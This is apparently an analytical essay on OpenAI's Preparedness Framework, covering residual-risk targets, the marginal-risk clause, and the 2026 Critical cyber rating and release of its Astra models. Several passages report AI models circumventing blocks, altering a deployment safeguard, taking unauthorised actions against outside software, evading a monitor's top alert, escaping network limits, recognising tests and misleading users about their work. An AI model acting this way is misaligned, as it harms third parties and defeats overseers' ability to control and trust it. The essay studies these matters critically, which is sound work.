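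Attackers can also try again. At 0.5 percent per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI closes an account the first time the monitor catches an attempt, each attempt has a 9.5 percent chance of ending in a ban and a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, so each account has only a 5 percent chance of ever succeeding. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts is back to a 64 percent chance. This is why identity checks matter even when the other two layers work well, and why OpenAI suggests, as one test, having its own testers try to open many accounts without detection.

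### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI does not state whether 0.5 percent, 5 percent or any other figure would be low enough. When it announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. The framework describes a better process than the beta did and calls for a minimum result for every safeguard, but it gives none of those minimums and sets no limit on the residual risk. Stein-Perlman observes that the risk from any dangerous model should be sufficiently minimized, so the phrase adds very little.

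OpenAI's document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, has the same gap. It promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels" and to allow "appropriate safety margins", without numbers for either. It does usefully add a requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

Engineers in other industries have a more developed form of this, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case for the example above would start from a claim such as "this release will not make a biological attack by a novice significantly more likely". Supporting claims would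 follow, each based on test results: the model refuses most requests, the monitor catches most of the rest, and thieves cannot get the weights. A reviewer who reached the 0.5 percent figure would see that it assumes independence and could ask for evidence of that.

A Safeguards Report already contains many of these parts. A full safety case would add an explicit chain of reasoning from the test results to the conclusion, which a reviewer could challenge at any step. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, OpenAI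 listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

Even a well-argued safety case needs a standard for "safe enough", and a numerical target would supply one. In the earlier invented example, an unprotected model would add 450 expected deaths a year, and the limit was ten. If 0.5 percent of the dangerous help gets through, the figure falls to about 2 and the company can release the model. If 5 percent gets through, the figure is about 23 and the company cannot. Without a target, a company could describe either result as sufficient, whereas the target makes it clear that the decision depends on whether the two safeguards fail together.

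Companies have a good reason to avoid such targets. As Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability well. A precise figure could give false confidence. It would also publicly commit a company to accepting some chance of mass death, which may also deter companies, though the frameworks do not mention this.

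OpenAI could make its safeguard targets more specific, even though deaths are hard to estimate. It can measure how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak or how many attacks a monitor misses, and its process already requires a minimum result for each safeguard. It has published at least one operational target. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If a serious violation seems likely, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If OpenAI published similar figures for refusals and misuse monitoring, outsiders could check much of what "sufficiently minimize" now leaves to its judgment. Some figures might help attackers, but OpenAI could give those to auditors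 instead of publishing them.

### The marginal risk clause

However high the standard is, OpenAI has reserved the right to lower it. Version 2 introduced a clause on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other available systems already create. It applies if another developer develops or releases a model that is High or Critical without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that capability area on three conditions:

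- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause on rival releases covers Critical models, but it lets OpenAI only weaken its safeguards, not remove them. OpenAI can also release a Critical model without using the clause if its safeguards are sufficient.

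If anyone can download a model that gives a terrorist the same help without refusing, OpenAI's refusals mostly send the terrorist to that model. Yet safeguards sometimes block legitimate researchers, and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own research adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covers. A company that accepts such drawbacks alone may fall behind a rival that does not, while gaining little safety. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks they studied explicitly lists competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards, although it is an obvious concern.

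They find this reasoning fragile. To use it properly, a company must establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little to the total risk. Developers struggle to rate their own models, as the precautionary ratings showed, and they know much less about a competitor's. Outsiders cannot see some safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may also be inclined to overrate its own safeguards and underrate a rival's.

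A second poorly protected model can increase the risk of misuse even when it is no more capable than the first, so a correct assessment of the rival's model may not be enough to justify lowering safeguards. Attackers might not know that the rival's model exists, or might find it harder to run than a product they already use. They might also combine two models with different strengths and achieve more than they could with either alone.

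The argument fails almost completely for misaligned models. A terrorist needs only one source of advice, but each model that might escape human control adds a separate danger. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control. With two such models, the chance that at least one does so rises to 1.99 percent if the risks are independent, and the models might make each other more dangerous. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for safeguards against misalignment, but its first condition should prevent OpenAI from relaxing them if the company honestly assesses whether that condition is met.

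### How two small steps become a large one

Williams and colleagues also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company adds only a little risk but the total keeps growing. OpenAI's third condition should help prevent this. If two companies each promised to stay more protective than the other, and both could measure protection perfectly, only the stricter one could lower its safeguards, and it would have to stop before it reached the other's level. The laxer company would still set the standard, which is bad, but the two companies couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

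But companies cannot measure perfectly. Suppose two companies each face 1,000 serious attempts a year and let 5 succeed, and each overestimates the other's failures by 20 percent. Company A believes that B lets 6 succeed, so it relaxes its safeguards until 5.5 succeed, believing it is still the safer of the two. B now believes that A lets 6.6 succeed, and relaxes to 6.05. They continue taking turns, each relaxing to 10 percent above the other's true figure.

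| Point in the sequence | Successful attempts at A | Successful attempts at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| After A's first change | 5.5 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| After two changes each | 6.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| After four changes each | 9.7 | 10.7 | 20.5 |

No single change raises the total by more than 10 percent, so each company might honestly decide that it had not "meaningfully" increased the overall risk. After four changes each, the total has doubled. Public acknowledgment would help only if the companies published figures precise enough for an outsider to add up. It would help more if each company had to compare the total with its starting level rather than its level after the last change.

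### What other developers allow

Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their reasons for doing so. The policies differ mainly in where they make this comparison.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical, because attackers could use the other one. Meta would then have no safeguards to lower and no change to announce. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after inhaling asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen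 ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but kept the option of lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. That option is easier to defend, since there is less reason to guard a model's weights closely when thieves can download an equivalent. Microsoft and Amazon are less specific. They consider what a model adds to existing tools, and Microsoft explicitly includes models with open weights among those tools.

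Anthropic has changed its approach the most. In 2023 it said it would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but it did not promise to stay safer than the other developer.

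The current policy, version 3.4, reverses the form of the clause. Because Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standards regardless of what others do, an appendix sets out when competitors' conduct would oblige it to do more:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
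- If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, which can only permit lower standards, these commitments could raise them. But Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor with a comparable model is careful, so a single reckless company could release Anthropic from it. Anthropic would then be left with its own plans and a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is firmer on this point.

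Anthropic's procedure is stronger than OpenAI's. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. OpenAI's chief executive could apply the marginal risk clause without the board's prior approval.

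### The charge of a race to the bottom

Critics attacked OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions and that none of its promises were fixed.

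OpenAI had anticipated the charge and included the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It also argues that extra safeguards achieve less once a rival has raised the baseline risk. Stein-Perlman, who is otherwise very critical of the company, thought the clause was good. He did not trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rivals, but thought a public promise to do so was better than none. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

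That defense is partly persuasive, because a company under pressure might weaken its safeguards anyway, and it is better if it has to announce that it has done so. But OpenAI may not need the clause to weaken its safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard without a formal adjustment, and so without an announcement. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing, because OpenAI publishes no fixed level for "sufficient".

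No developer appears to have publicly invoked a clause of this kind. Williams and colleagues, writing in October 2025, named no case. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, "has not yet arisen", although it had already rewritten its policy to prepare for it. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, it based the decision on its own protections and did not cite weaker ones at other developers.

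Common rules would remove much of the need for such clauses, because a company would no longer have to choose between its safeguards and its market position. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, and offered to develop voluntary standards with other developers in the meantime. It has also argued for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards" (quoted in BusinessToday, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). Its latest proposal would require all leading developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared capability thresholds (summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

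## What happened when a model reached the highest threshold

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. When the company adopted these rules in April 2025, it had no Critical model and had not worked out what the Critical standard would contain. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

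Read literally, the word "specified" lets OpenAI resume work once it has written down adequate safeguards, even if engineers have not finished building them. The requirement for safeguards during development has to cover the time until they are built. OpenAI first had to apply both rules in August 2026, to its unreleased model Astra, and it had not updated the framework by then.

### From the July breach to the September release

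Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI's production safeguards were off at the time as part of testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. That conclusion is reassuring about OpenAI's products but much less so about its research, because testers turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

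After the breach, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. The breach triggered this pause, rather than a capability threshold, and OpenAI had not rated the model responsible as Critical.

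After several days of testing, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company said it was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of every task in which Astra acted as an agent. It paused only internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework actually calls for a halt.

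On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. Some work on Astra met the strictest security requirements and continued, but many tasks remained paused. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the delay mostly affected later models.

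OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that a limited set of organizations would get the model that day and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

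### The evidence for the Critical rating

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerned whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, which is one of the two routes to Critical. The company compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reported further tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

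| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (262 challenges, four attempts each) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems (22 targets) | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 86 | 34 |
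| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete long attack scenarios at least once (10 scenarios) | 9 | 6 |
| Evasion challenges, run by Irregular | Avoid detection (average success) | 52% | 51% |

The SRE-Bench percentages mean that Astra solved 260 challenges and Sol solved 180, and Astra needed about a quarter as much output. SRE-Bench's developers built the test from private programs, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Sandbox Bench is the most directly relevant to OpenAI's own safety because it uses the kinds of software that help contain a model. OpenAI says that its security does not depend on this software alone, because further layers surround it. Astra did better than Sol in almost every area, but it was no better at avoiding detection.

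Astra got a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench, but it had probably seen some of the flaws in it before. OpenAI therefore made a version from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39 percent on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology company's review of the model. It did much better than Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On the harder ExploitGym, it scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. These are large gains, but Astra still failed more often than it succeeded on both tests.

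OpenAI's strongest evidence came from trials on real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some ordinary research tools, and let it divide the work among as many as 64 copies of itself. They could supervise it for safety and check its results but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the browser copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the developers of both products and did not name the products.

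Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the company described only two. Irregular may have defined "fully hardened" more strictly, or given Astra less time and fewer copies.

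The Critical rating was therefore a judgment call, and OpenAI could have made a reasonable case for High. To its credit, it chose the rating that required stronger safeguards and more delay, despite commercial pressure to choose the lower one.

### How OpenAI argued that the release was safe

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards worked against malicious users and against harmful actions by Astra itself. Its misuse scenarios included disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system that would cost billions of dollars. That loss is far smaller than the hundreds of billions in the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI was planning for attacks that fell short of that definition.

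On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra somewhat, because OpenAI had other AI models write the jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models. It also used some of those attacking models in Astra's training, though half of the test prompts came from one it had kept out. These figures cover the model alone, while the released product also has classifiers that look for signs of misuse and can block an answer.

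Four outside companies tried to break the full set of protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safety rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks. OpenAI countered these before the release. It expects some widely reusable jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

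Security professionals need some of the abilities that OpenAI blocks for other users. Under Daybreak Blue, a level of access for vetted users, Astra completed 92 percent of tasks that required a working demonstration of a security flaw, compared with 2.4 percent under the standard settings. It completed 76.9 percent of broader authorized attack exercises, up from 7.4 percent. Refusals provide much less protection with these users, and OpenAI relies more on checking who they are and watching what they do. Axios noted that the standard limits also block some legitimate defensive work by other users.

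To test Astra's own behavior, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach. It added a "honeypot", a tempting target outside the assigned task that a well-behaved model should leave alone. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4 percent of trials and Astra never did. OpenAI ran an updated version later in September, in which Sol's figure rose to 59.6 percent and Astra's stayed at zero. Other tests pointed the same way but not as cleanly:

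- After a second AI system had blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 percent of trials, and Astra never did.
- After a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of trials, and Astra did so in 19 percent.
- In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, monitors flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

The last figure is a rate of about 630 per million tasks. OpenAI cautions that it does not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the model differently. But it shows that a model with a perfect honeypot score can still overstep. In one flagged case, Astra changed a safeguard that limited which software could go live, because the safeguard was blocking a user's request.

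Outside testers were more doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took unauthorized action against outside software projects in 60 of 499 trials. With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. On 28 September, the institute reported that Astra took such action more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding conflicts with OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-aligned model, at least for the kind of situation that had just led to a real breach.

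Part of the disagreement may come from Astra's awareness of being tested. In the institute's trials, it often considered whether the environment was simulated, and it might have behaved better if it had believed the targets were real. The same awareness could have made its honeypot results look too good. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version. In 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests provided little evidence either way.

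OpenAI's second line of defense is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can pause or end a task. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, a purpose-built monitor with a full view caught nearly every attempt, but Astra sometimes avoided the production system's highest-priority alert, which pages the security team. The monitor also runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before it reacts. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can issue a warning but cannot stop the task.

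OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It released the model anyway because it considered good alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer. But both layers are weaker against a model that recognizes tests and controls what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not published the limit.

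### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI published enough dates to allow a fairly close comparison with the framework.

| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models with code execution or internet-capable tools in research clusters | Immediately after the July breach | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the breach | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
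| Astra activities that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Case by case, with many still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. Its rule allowed development to continue only if the company had already specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The 7 August announcement is evidence that it had, because it listed the new controls and made work on Astra conditional on meeting them. But on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the breach, so it apparently developed at least some of the standard while smaller-scale training continued.

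The large run fits the rule better. OpenAI kept it on hold until it had put higher requirements for the training environment in place, then restarted it. A halt also mattered most for this run, because large amounts of further training could produce a more dangerous model. However, OpenAI's posts describe the controls but not a complete Critical standard, so outsiders cannot check whether the requirements were strict enough or when the company finished them.

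OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply until it confirmed the rating on 1 September. The new requirements were in place by then, so on this reading the company complied. But OpenAI had long treated models as High when it could not rule that level out, and it tightened Astra's security in August on the same grounds. Requiring a halt only after the rating is confirmed would also let development continue during the weeks when the company knew least about the danger.

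The requirement to minimize risk during development is harder to check. Besides the monitoring and security controls, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, made the model pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and limited internal use at first. OpenAI published a summary of the Safeguards Report behind its decision to release Astra, but it published no comparable conclusion about the preceding weeks of development.

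On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but it then released the model under version 2. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before such a release, but it had not promised to, so this was not strictly a violation. It still defeated much of the purpose of an if-then commitment, because OpenAI had to decide on safeguards within weeks, with the release already pending.

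In OpenAI's account, the framework worked as intended. It gave the company a threshold to test against and a reason to hold work back, and the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted the company's plans to go beyond the framework as an admission that it was outdated. The article also described OpenAI as having halted frontier training, although smaller-scale training continued.

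A more serious criticism is that the framework's strictest rule, the duty to halt development, did not cover the model that caused real harm by breaking into another company's systems. The rule applies only to Critical models, and OpenAI had not classified this one as Critical. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger, since version 2 of the framework warns about models that break out of their sandboxes. A watchdog group has also complained about OpenAI under California's SB 53, but whether any of the company's conduct violates that law is a separate question.

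### The models after GPT-6 Astra

On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cybersecurity, so the Critical rule did not apply. OpenAI had planned to release the next version of Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but called off the launch after internal testing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. The new version wrote better and was less likely to stop before finishing complicated jobs.

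It was also worse in two ways that matter for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes continued without asking, and used outside tools and services when this could be risky. Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI abandoned this version but hopes to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model.

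OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though no capability threshold required it to. The company had relied on alignment as its main protection against harmful actions by GPT-6 Astra, and a successor more likely to exceed its instructions would have weakened that protection. The decision is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's safety standards can stop a release, but it is hard to verify because the company described the problems in general terms and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model.

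At about the same time, OpenAI again halted training on its most powerful models. Digital Trends reported that an agent had found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said that this was unrelated to the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The consequences seem to have been much milder than in July, but the incident showed that OpenAI's network controls still had gaps after the company redesigned them that summer to prevent unauthorized internet access.

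By November, OpenAI had introduced staged safety reviews and safety cases. These could make the Critical rule easier to apply, because they create fixed points at which someone has to decide whether work may continue. GPT-6.2 Astra, the second Critical model to go on sale, came out in mid-November.

### The UK institute's test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the results of testing both Critical models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy had stronger security than an earlier test network, which was small and weakly defended, and its designers had not planted any route for an attacker to find. The models had to gain administrative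 control of the company's research systems.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. Twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

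The test fills a gap in OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating. OpenAI's experts had mainly shown that Astra could find and exploit flaws in individual products. The other way to reach Critical is to devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from a general goal. The institute gave the models only an objective. The models did their own security research, built or repaired tools, and came up with new techniques, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had not seen this behavior on its earlier networks.

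Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login details. The network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The institute had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most real organizations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services.

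The lack of defenders may be the most important of these conditions. Irregular had found no real improvement in GPT-6 Astra's ability to avoid detection, and the model's median run took almost two days, which would give an alert security team time to react. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable team. He added, in comments quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that they also did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization.

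Other conditions could have made the models look weaker than they are. Better supporting software, a larger budget or an expert directing the model might have improved the results. Engadget reported that the institute believes the models are probably more capable than it measured. The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, a criminal group with access to an unprotected copy could afford many attempts.

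The institute tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so its results do not show that a customer could do the same with the public version. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale with stricter protections against high-risk cyber assistance and extra security checks for users who want broader access. That reply is fair, but it means the release's safety depends almost entirely on those protections and on nobody stealing the weights.

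GPT-6.2 Astra completed the task at about 40 percent of GPT-6 Astra's cost, less than three months after the older model's release. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, so further progress in hacking cannot trigger a new threshold. OpenAI has to notice when the existing safeguards are no longer enough for a more capable model, and decide for itself whether to stop again.

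## How the frameworks are revised

OpenAI and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents. This makes sense because nobody writing rules for chatbots in 2023 could foresee everything agents would do in 2026. But a company that can rewrite a promise may be tempted to do so when keeping it becomes difficult. The value of a framework therefore depends partly on who can change it and which rules have changed so far.

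### Who can change the rules

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but a review does not have to produce a new version. The 2023 beta set no deadline for reviews but, unlike version 2, it required staff who wanted a change to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it.

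Anthropic gives its board a larger role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. OpenAI makes no such promise in the Preparedness Framework, although laws now require some publication.

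Requiring approval before a rule changes is a better check than the power to intervene afterwards. But both companies can loosen a rule without the consent of anyone outside the company, and the looser rule can apply immediately, even to a model already in training.

### OpenAI's beta and version 2 compared

| Subject | 2023 beta | Version 2 (April 2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical | Clearer, but with fewer early signs of a growing risk |
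| Release | Risk after mitigation must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Looser, because the old limit had a written description |
| Further development | Risk after mitigation must be high or lower | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Looser on paper, because the beta called for mitigations to be in place |
| Categories | Four, plus "unknown unknowns" | Three tracked, five under research | Clearer criteria, looser coverage |
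| Testing safeguards | Rerun the capability tests on the protected model | Test each safeguard, including against attackers | Stricter, because a model that refuses a plain question no longer passes |
| Tests during training | After every doubling of effective computing power | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | Looser |
| Model version tested | Includes versions trained further for a particular misuse | A version that rarely refuses, with further training if attackers could do the same | Looser, but closer to what most attackers can do |
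| Outside checks | Independent audits of results, at intervals the advisory group sets | Outside testing if OpenAI finds it warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Emergency practice | Safety drills, at least yearly | "Deprioritized" | Looser |
| Reports to the board | Monthly, without the board having to ask | A board committee can demand reports | Looser |
| Use inside the company | Release limit covers external use | Covers major internal agents; some High models need safeguards against misalignment | Stricter |
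| Rivals' models | No clause | OpenAI may lower safeguards under conditions | Looser |

The old release limit still allowed OpenAI to sell a model with high-risk abilities if the version with safeguards scored medium. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium could still cut the time an attacker needed for important tasks by more than half. OpenAI also planned to measure the remaining risk by rerunning its capability tests, an approach it later called flawed.

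OpenAI was right to abandon that method, but it also dropped the defined limit on the remaining risk, when it could have kept the limit and found a better way to measure the risk. OpenAI explained that the terms "low" and "medium" had played no operational part in its work. This is odd, because a model could be released only if its remaining risk was no higher than "medium". OpenAI probably wrote this because no model had yet exceeded that level, since it also wrote that its models' own limitations had kept them safe until then.

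Revisions have raised some thresholds and lowered others. Under the beta, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires only success against many well-defended critical systems. This made the framework stricter, because a model can reach the new threshold more easily. Astra failed more than half of the ExploitGym tasks, so under the old wording OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for rating it below Critical, at least on that criterion.

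Version 2 raised the threshold for new biological threats. The beta's high level included a model that let an expert create any new threat, even a weak one, because a weak new threat might be an early sign of a catastrophic one. Version 2 includes only "highly dangerous" new threats, which it places at the Critical level. A model that helps experts make weaker new agents therefore reaches neither High nor Critical unless it also helps novices make known ones. The beta also treated a model as critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems under the security in place at the time. OpenAI now studies self-replication as a Research Category, with no threshold.

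Version 2 includes a useful but incomplete log of twelve key changes. The log includes the decision to put less weight on safety drills, but omits the removal of the monthly reports, the routine audits and the tests after each doubling of computing power. It also omits that the beta gave many of these duties to a named Preparedness team. If the beta's text had still applied in August 2026, OpenAI would have broken its own rules by dissolving the team, as the Financial Times reported it did.

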